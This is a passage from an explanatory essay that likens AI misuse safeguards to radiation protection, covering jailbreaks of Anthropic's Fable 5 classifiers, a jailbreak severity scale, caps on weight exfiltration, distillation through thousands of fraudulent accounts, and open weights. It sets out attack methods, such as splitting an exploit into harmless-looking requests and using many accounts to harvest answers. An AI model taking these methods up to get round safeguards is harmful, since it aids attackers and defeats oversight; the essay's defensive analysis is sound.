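A hired tester and a criminal can send exactly the same request. Anthropic notes that the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A classifier that reads only text cannot determine either, however well its developers train it. Vetting can establish both, which is a good reason to use distance for people the shield would wrongly stop. Anthropic removes only the shield that gets in the way of their work. Glasswing's defenders use the model without the hacking classifiers, and the company planned to give selected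 biologists a version without the biology classifiers but with the hacking ones.

A radiation technician is protected by distance and lead at once, so their effects multiply. Here most people face either vetting or classifiers. Someone who steals a Glasswing partner's account faces no hacking classifier, and someone who gets past Fable 5's classifiers doesn't need to be vetted. In both cases, the remaining protections are the model's training to refuse and Anthropic's monitoring, for which the company keeps all traffic for 30 days.

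Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the "safety margin". Industrial radiographers, who look for cracks in welds with a portable radiation source, can rope off more ground than the dose limit requires, so someone who ducks under the rope is still some way from danger. Similarly, a minor jailbreak of Fable 5 may get help with something the classifiers normally block, but not with anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

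Before the launch, Anthropic predicted that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Manufacturers rate safes in a similar way, by how long a skilled burglar would need to break in, though lead shielding has no such rating. A rating in days is useful only if somebody notices the break-in and can repair the barrier in time.

The tests roughly supported the prediction. The UK's AI Security Institute needed a few hours to get answers to single hacking questions, and about two more days to sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. It had not managed a complete attack by launch. In a public contest, about 1,000 hours of attempts on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards produced no universal jailbreak, though contestants found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, fairly simple task. Contestants could not rewind the conversation after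 a block or automate their attempts on a large scale, both of which real attackers might do.

### The order of 12 June

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. The order, effective immediately, required Anthropic to block access for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could not keep only foreign nationals at a distance and withdrew both models from everyone.

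The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained against the reported technique. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. But it also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

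Blocking 99 per cent equals about 6.6 half-value layers, but only against this one technique. Engineers also have to rate lead for a particular gamma-ray energy, but that energy is fixed for a source such as caesium, while an attacker can switch techniques.

### Two readings of the bypass

During the suspension, Anthropic repeated the Amazon researchers' work on other models. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. On this reading, the bypass reached only the safety margin, and the government cut off a model for giving help that anyone could get elsewhere.

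Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The government's security concern is easier to understand given what officials could know on 12 June. The model behind the classifiers could, by Anthropic's own account, find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Within three days of its release, officials had a report of outsiders getting round the safeguards, and British testers had already made progress towards a broader jailbreak. No one had yet made the comparison with weaker models. Officials had to consider what the next bypass might release as well as what this one had released.

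A small leak is also more worrying in a classifier than in a lead wall, because an attacker can try to widen it. The later tests favour Anthropic's view of this bypass, and nobody had reported a universal jailbreak by the end of June. This evidence does not show that the worry was unreasonable when the government acted.

The form of the order is harder to justify. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, and withdrawing Mythos 5 left the defenders without it for two weeks.

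### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the difficulty in June was that companies and officials had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version at the start of July, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

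- **Capability gain:** How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** On how many different attack tasks does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

The sum of the scores determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but may not lower it.

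The nuclear industry has a similar scale for accidents, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. It runs from 0 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the last. It too is mainly meant to help operators, governments and the public talk about an event in the same terms.

When each step on a scale multiplies the danger, adding scores multiplies the quantities behind them, much as adding half-value layers multiplies their effect. But a plain sum would give a fairly high score to a jailbreak that was well known and easy to use but gave its users no added capability. Anthropic prevents this with a rule that any jailbreak scoring zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0. If weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5, their bypass would probably be rated CJS-0.

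The scale does not give AI a unit like the sievert, because the same output can score differently on different dates. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. The discoverability score also jumps when somebody posts a secret technique online. The dose from a caesium source, by contrast, doesn't depend on what other sources are nearby or on who knows about it.

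Scoring capability gain therefore means testing the alternatives first. This testing took up much of the two weeks in June, so an agreed scale might not have prevented the order, though it could have shortened the argument afterwards. The people who wrote the scale would also be grading failures of their own products, which gives them a reason to grade low.

### What the barrier costs

Because Fable and Mythos share their weights, the difference between their scores is a direct measure of what the shield costs on ordinary work. A blogger, paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, pointed to a 5.1-point gap between the versions released in September. The test was Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, formal proofs and software for graphics chips. The figures published by Anthropic confirm the gap:

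| Version | Test | Fable | Mythos | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42% | 45% | 3 |
| 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% | 60.9% | 5.1 |
| 5.2 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 75.3% | 0.7 |

The gap for version 5.1 is about twice its standard error, so luck alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 25. Luck is even less likely to be the explanation because paddo quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". If every interrupted run scored zero and the interrupted tasks were of average difficulty, the safeguards interrupted about 8 per cent of runs. If Opus 4.8 completed some of the interrupted runs, the share was higher.

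Few users see exactly this five-point loss. It may be far larger for someone who often writes code that triggers the classifiers, and it is zero if their work never does.

As the main model improves, each task diverted to a fixed fallback also loses more performance. That may be why the gap did not shrink between versions 5 and 5.1, even though paddo reports that Anthropic counted 60 per cent fewer false positives from the cyber safeguards. The difference between the two gaps is too small, given the margins of error, to be sure that the gap changed.

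Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores for both forms of the model on only one test. The 0.7-point difference is small enough to be noise, and the test is different from before, so the result can't show that the barrier now lowers scores less. On hacking and protein design, where the barrier should lower scores the most, the page lists only Mythos 5.2.

The blogger also argued that attacks succeed through the fallback, making the safety mechanism the weakest link. This is true in some tests but not in general. In the coding test described earlier, every successful prompt injection by the stronger version of Shade came through a fallback model. In the browser tests, paddo counted 29 successes, 21 against fallback models and eight against Fable 5.1 itself. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the fallback made no difference.

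As another side effect, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaves slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 when people ask for harmful help, because the older models it falls back to take some actions that the newer one would not. But the older models can do less damage, which makes the difference less serious.

The barrier against misuse held up well in September. Trajectory Labs, a security testing firm, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and made more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, the testers got one by splitting the job into requests that looked harmless and using a less capable model for the critical steps. This resembles radiation that passes over a wall and scatters down behind it. A thicker wall would not help much, because each request to Fable 5.1 was of a kind that Anthropic means to allow. Anthropic expects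 that the less capable models could have done about as well on their own, in which case Fable 5.1 added little.

### A head start for defenders

Glasswing also put time between the public and the capability. Its partners received Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, in April, about two months before the release of Fable 5.

Laboratories use delay in a similar way with short-lived radioactive waste. Phosphorus-32 has a half-life of about 14 days, so roughly a thousandth of it is left after twenty weeks in a locked store. Unlike phosphorus, which decays by itself, software flaws disappear only if somebody repairs them. If defenders repaired half of the remaining flaws each month, a two-month head start would leave a quarter for attackers to find.

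It is unclear how many they did repair. Winsome Marketing, a marketing blog that cites The Hacker News, gives a tally that covers only discoveries: more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities found through Glasswing by June, with 1,094 confirmed as high or critical in severity. An unrepaired flaw remains open to attackers, who would also have good reason to steal a list of such flaws.

The Firefox test illustrates why fixing flaws matters more than finding them. In a separate project with Mozilla, which makes the browser, Claude Opus 4.6 found crashes in Firefox 147, and version 148 fixed the flaws behind them. Mythos 5 turned those crashes into working exploits in 88.4 per cent of trials, although the test left out some of the browser's other defences. The exploits should be useless against anyone who has installed version 148, but the head start doesn't protect people who never update the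 browser.

The head start only partly ended on 9 June, because Fable 5's classifiers kept most of the model's hacking ability from the public. Anthropic has since let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, first with Opus 5 in July and then with Fable 5.1 in September. It still blocks such searches of compiled programs, the form in which software runs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't.

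In this respect, shielding and separation in time reinforce each other. The classifiers give defenders more time to make repairs, and each repair reduces the harm if the classifiers later fail. Anthropic has also promised the government a head start through expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities, according to Quartz (2026). But Anthropic can set the length of a head start only for its own models. The head start ends sooner if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, or if a downloadable model catches up.

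## Copying the model: bandwidth caps, distillation and open weights

Vetting and classifiers protect the public only while the developer controls every computer that runs the model. Similarly, walls shield people from a radioactive source only while it stays behind them. In 1987 two scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a caesium-137 source from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic and sold it to a scrapyard. People passed round the glowing powder inside it, and four of them died.

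Copying a model leaves the original in place, so its developer may not notice, whereas stealing caesium leaves an empty machine behind. Whoever holds the copied weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, vetting or monitoring. The Brazilian authorities recovered most of the caesium, but nobody can be sure of having deleted every copy of a file. A developer can lose control of a model through theft, through a rival's imitation of its answers, or by publishing it.

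### A speed limit for stolen weights

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. More than 100 security controls guard the weights, many of them common good practice at other companies. Anthropic describes one control as more unusual, a limit on how fast data can leave the computing environments where the weights are stored.

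The limit takes advantage of the size of the file. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, fills 2 terabytes. Anthropic does not publish exact sizes, though Anthropic has described its weights as "multi-terabyte". The time needed to copy them follows from

amount = rate × time

which has the same form as the rule for radiation dose, and it holds exactly. A line that carries 10 million bits a second (10 Mbit/s) carries no more for an expert than for a beginner. At 10 billion bits a second (10 Gbit/s), an illustrative 2-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to copy. At 10 Mbit/s it takes 18.5 days.

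A radiation worker wants a short exposure, whereas the defenders here want the theft to take as long as possible so that somebody notices. Anthropic's security systems look for unusual outgoing traffic and can block it. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the defenders have a 10 per cent chance of noticing on each day of copying. The thief's chance of finishing a copy that takes t days is then 0.9ᵗ:

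| Outgoing rate | Time for 2 terabytes | Chance of finishing | Time for 0.5 terabytes | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 99.8% | 7 minutes | Over 99.9% |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 82% | 11 hours | 95% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 14% | 4.6 days | 61% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 1 in 300 million | 46 days | 0.8% |

On this assumption, every 6.6 days of copying halves the thief's chance of going unnoticed, just as a half-value layer of lead halves the radiation passing through it. The bottom row is too optimistic, though, because the daily chance of noticing a leak probably falls as the thief slows down and the leak looks more like ordinary traffic. If nobody monitors the traffic, the cap only delays the loss.

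The right-hand columns show the effect of compression. Developers often shrink a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, which loses some quality. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size. Because there is less to copy, the thief's chance of success in the 10 Mbit/s row rises from 14 to 61 per cent. A cautious planner would set the cap for the smallest version worth stealing, rather than for the file as stored.

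A language model passes text through its layers in order, so half of its weights are nearly worthless to a thief, although a skilled one could perhaps repair a small gap by retraining. Like a radiation burn, weight theft does little harm below a threshold, so defenders who stop an 18-day theft on day nine have prevented almost all the harm. A technician who leaves halfway through a job, by contrast, has already taken on half the cancer risk.

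Stolen data do not decay, so someone who copies half of a model's weights in March and the rest in September has all of them, unless the developer has replaced the model by then, since halves of two different versions do not fit together. Ten exits capped at 10 Mbit/s each also allow a combined 100 Mbit/s. Defenders therefore need a running total across all exits and over many months, just as a radiation worker needs a dose record as well as a meter.

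The cap on outgoing data has to leave room for the company's answers to customers. A 500-word answer takes about 3 kilobytes, so a million a day need only 0.3 Mbit/s, and 2 terabytes would hold nearly 700 million. Such a cap would be much harder to run at a company that sold video.

The bandwidth cap also doesn't cover weights carried out on a disk. Anthropic relies on other controls for that. An employee who needs the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and Anthropic says the permission expires automatically.

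### From a cap to an air gap

Anthropic called its bandwidth cap "preliminary" in 2025. It hoped eventually to lower the cap so far that even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would find it very hard to copy the model before being noticed. The company has not published the rate it allows, so outsiders cannot calculate how long copying would take.

The cap was still in place in the summer of 2026. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists it among ten controls on the weights. In the public version of the risk report, Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. The protections are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that attack with newly discovered flaws. Anthropic says no leading developer can yet stop either of those.

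Reducing the rate to zero would turn the time limit into separation, creating what security engineers call an air gap, a network with no connection to any other. Anthropic described the cap from the start as a step toward this, but in May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, according to its safety roadmap, it had built prototypes to measure how much productivity its staff would lose, though these lacked matching physical security. It also planned to run some models for users in isolated environments soon.

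The company has also built a prototype that checks whether the text leaving its servers came from a particular set of weights. This might catch a thief who disguised stolen weights as the model's answers, because the model would not have generated that text.

A smaller breach in April shows why the weights get so much more protection than access to the model. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about the breach. Cancelling the key would not have stopped them if they had copied the weights.

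### Distillation through thousands of accounts

A rival can copy much of what a model can do without its weights, by sending it a great many requests and training another model on the answers. This technique is called distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. A bandwidth cap doesn't prevent a rival from distilling a model, because the cap has to let answers through to users. Sixteen million answers of 3 kilobytes total about 48 gigabytes, a fortieth of the illustrative file of weights.

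Sixteen million is roughly the number in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February. The company accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave larger figures:

| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
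|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls on advanced chips, so it has reasons to stress the problem. It says it traced the traffic through network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies.

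The obvious countermeasure is a limit on each account, like Bing Chat's original 50 turns a day. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 860 for each account. How many accounts it would have needed to keep up that pace under a limit depends on how strict the limit is:

| Daily limit per account | Accounts needed for 3 million exchanges a day |
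|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 60,000 |
| 10 | 300,000 |

A limit of 50 requests a day per account would have hindered Alibaba, but it would also have cut off honest programmers whose agents make hundreds of requests a day. It would not have affected Moonshot, which sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, an average of fewer than six a day per account.

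Accounts are also easy to replace. In February Anthropic described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' traffic. Even with a limit of 50 exchanges a day per account, that network could collect 16 million exchanges in 16 days. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

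Even these numbers may overstate how much a rival needs. Anthropic's August risk report counts a distillation attack as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and makes the copy measurably better at high-risk work such as hacking. Half the accounts in that reseller network could supply enough transcripts by providing one each, so no per-account limit above zero would prevent this.

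A dose badge works because each worker has only one body, but one person or organisation can easily open many accounts. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the whole group, and it can require proof of identity. These measures bring it closer to a single count for each person or organisation. But SenseTime, another Chinese developer, got some of its material by buying records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Ordinary users had made those requests, so a count of SenseTime's own requests would have missed them.

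### Making each answer less useful

Developers can also reduce what a rival learns from each exchange, which is closer to shielding. Claude's users see a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and on some versions a smaller model shortens and rephrases Claude's remarks between actions. Anthropic tested these measures by training models on the altered transcripts. The copies improved clearly less at programming and hacking, while the results in biology were mixed.

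The company says these defences are not yet highly robust against someone trying to get past them. One developer sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different trick to extract Claude's reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the developer used the few tricks that worked in a larger campaign. Like attackers who practise prompt injections, it needed many attempts only once, to find tricks it could reuse.

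Some barriers held. Zhipu tried to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up because the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because, according to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees judged their safeguards to be weaker. The safeguards protected Fable but moved some of the problem to other models, because people, unlike radiation, can respond to a barrier by choosing another target. Anthropic expects a similar effect with theft in its risk report, since stealing the weights becomes more attractive as other routes become harder.

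Distillation matters to the public because a model trained on Claude's answers may gain Claude's abilities but does not inherit its safeguards. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model can become better at dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the exchanges it was trained on hardly mention either.

### A privacy budget

Limiting how much each person can ask fails when one person can pose as thousands. Statisticians solved a related problem by placing the limit on the information instead of on each person asking. Suppose a hospital answers questions about its patients only with totals. Someone can still learn whether Mr Silva has diabetes by asking how many patients have it, and then how many patients other than Mr Silva have it.

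Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ in one person's record, M the method that produces the answers, and S any group of possible answers. The method has a privacy loss of at most ε if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

whichever person and answers one picks. With ε = 0.1, an answer that had a 10 per cent chance without Mr Silva's record has at most an 11.1 per cent chance with it, so seeing the answer reveals very little about him.

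The losses add up, so two answers with losses of at most ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. The hospital can therefore set a limit on the total loss, called a privacy budget, and stop answering when the total reaches it. A budget of 1 allows ten answers at 0.1 each or a hundred at 0.01 each. Allowing more answers means adding more noise to each, so a count is typically off by about ten patients with ten answers and about a hundred patients with a hundred answers.

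Privacy loss resembles radiation dose more closely than counts of turns, hours or attempts do. It is a theorem that the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the losses from each answer, whereas the straight-line relation between radiation and cancer is an assumption at small doses. Over many answers, the true loss is often lower than the sum. The limit holds even if the questioner chooses each question after studying the earlier answers. It also holds if the questioner uses a thousand accounts, provided the hospital counts every answer against the same privacy budget. If two hospitals hold Mr Silva's records, somebody has to add their budgets together, just as somebody has to add up the doses of a worker employed at two nuclear plants.

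The theorem limits only what the answers reveal because one person's record was included. It does not hide facts about people in general, so a study can still show that smokers like Mr Silva are likely to fall ill. The protection is weaker for groups, and a family of five has five times the loss. The theorem also gives no protection if a thief copies the records themselves.

Differential privacy can't stop distillation, because a rival wants the model's general skill, which differential privacy is meant to preserve. A developer can use the whole privacy budget during training, and answering questions afterward causes no further privacy loss. The model would then reveal little about any single training document, but a rival could still copy how it writes software. Nobody has a comparable theorem limiting how much skill a model's answers give away, and a company that sells millions of answers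 a day could hardly stop answering when a budget ran out.

### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. After that, the developer cannot limit anyone's sessions, keep the model off a network or filter what it writes. Shielding fails in a similar way when someone inhales radioactive dust, because the source is already past the barrier.

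A downloaded model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but its new owner can train it further. Anthropic acknowledges in its ASL-3 rules that this will probably make safeguards easy to remove, and that a model with published weights might therefore be unable to pass the company's tests against misuse. At least one open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, had few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, the model refused none of the tasks it was given in offensive hacking or in biology with possible military uses.

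How much danger an open model adds depends on how far it trails the closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a public closed model first reached the open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. An average lag is therefore more useful than the lag on any single date. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Both methods compare public models, so the lag behind the leading companies' in-house models is longer.

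The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that the best open model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. It matched a closed model from four months earlier on short tasks and one from seven months earlier on long simulated attacks.

This lag limits how long other protections remain useful. Anthropic introduced its vetted access with Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the lag AISI measured holds, downloadable models would have comparable hacking skills four to seven months later, between August and November. A report of 29 October listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that Zhipu's newer GLM 5.3 could write working exploits for flaws in six releases of the Firefox browser. The model identified the flaws from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

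Distillation may partly explain why the lag is so short. Moonshot and Zhipu, which make Kimi and GLM, are on Anthropic's list. In February Anthropic argued that the Chinese developers' progress depends in significant part on what they extracted from American models. This is hard for outsiders to test, because the companies also do their own research. If Anthropic is right, a closed model's abilities can reach the public when a rival trains on its answers and then publishes the resulting weights.

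### The case for publishing

A developer cannot take back published weights, which is the basis of the main arguments both for and against publishing them. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also lists the benefits AISI sees: users can run an open model privately, adapt it and save money, and no provider can change it or shut it down. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, everyone lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks, which could not have happened to a company running a downloaded model.

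Publishing a model's weights removes the public's distance from the model, but it also lets users keep confidential data at a distance from outsiders by running the model privately. A hospital can install an open model on a network with no internet connection, so that patient records never leave the building. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude, along with passwords and surveillance data. Customers who ran Kimi's published weights on their own computers would have avoided this.

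Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) also describes people whom no company would serve for profit. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. A Swiss public consortium has released a national model with its data and training code. Mozilla has long championed open software, so it is not a neutral source, but none of these projects seems likely to help anyone build a weapon.

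Open weights also help safety research. Zhao's experiments on long tasks and the tests of seven layered safeguards both used open models, and researchers need a model's weights to study its internal workings.

These benefits don't all require publishing the most capable models. A small model is enough to diagnose cassava disease, for example. The hard cases are large models with strong skills in hacking or biology, which are useful both to companies that need to protect their secrets and to criminals. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data before publishing, the equivalent of using a weaker radiation source. This is more robust than training the model to refuse, because nobody can unlock what the model never learned, though someone with the right data could teach it later. A developer can also wait to publish until defenders have had time to prepare, but this only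 works if competitors wait too. According to Mozilla, American politicians debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### What those exposed can still do

Once the weights are public, any remaining protection has to come from the people and organisations at risk and the companies that supply them. They too can use time, distance and shielding.

Time matters most for software repairs. If an attacker can turn a published repair into an exploit within a day, and users receive the update after ten days, the users are exposed for nine days. Cutting the wait to five days reduces that to four. Mozilla and others who publish their source code could shorten the gap by sending out the update when they publish the repair. Users can shorten it by installing updates promptly. Defenders can also run the same open model on their own software and repair the flaws it finds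 before an attacker finds them.

Distance means disconnecting systems that don't need a connection, such as a factory's control system. An attacker then can't reach them over the internet, whether using a downloaded model or a hosted one.

Barriers can be placed at the point where a plan needs something physical. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is, whichever model the customer used to design the DNA.
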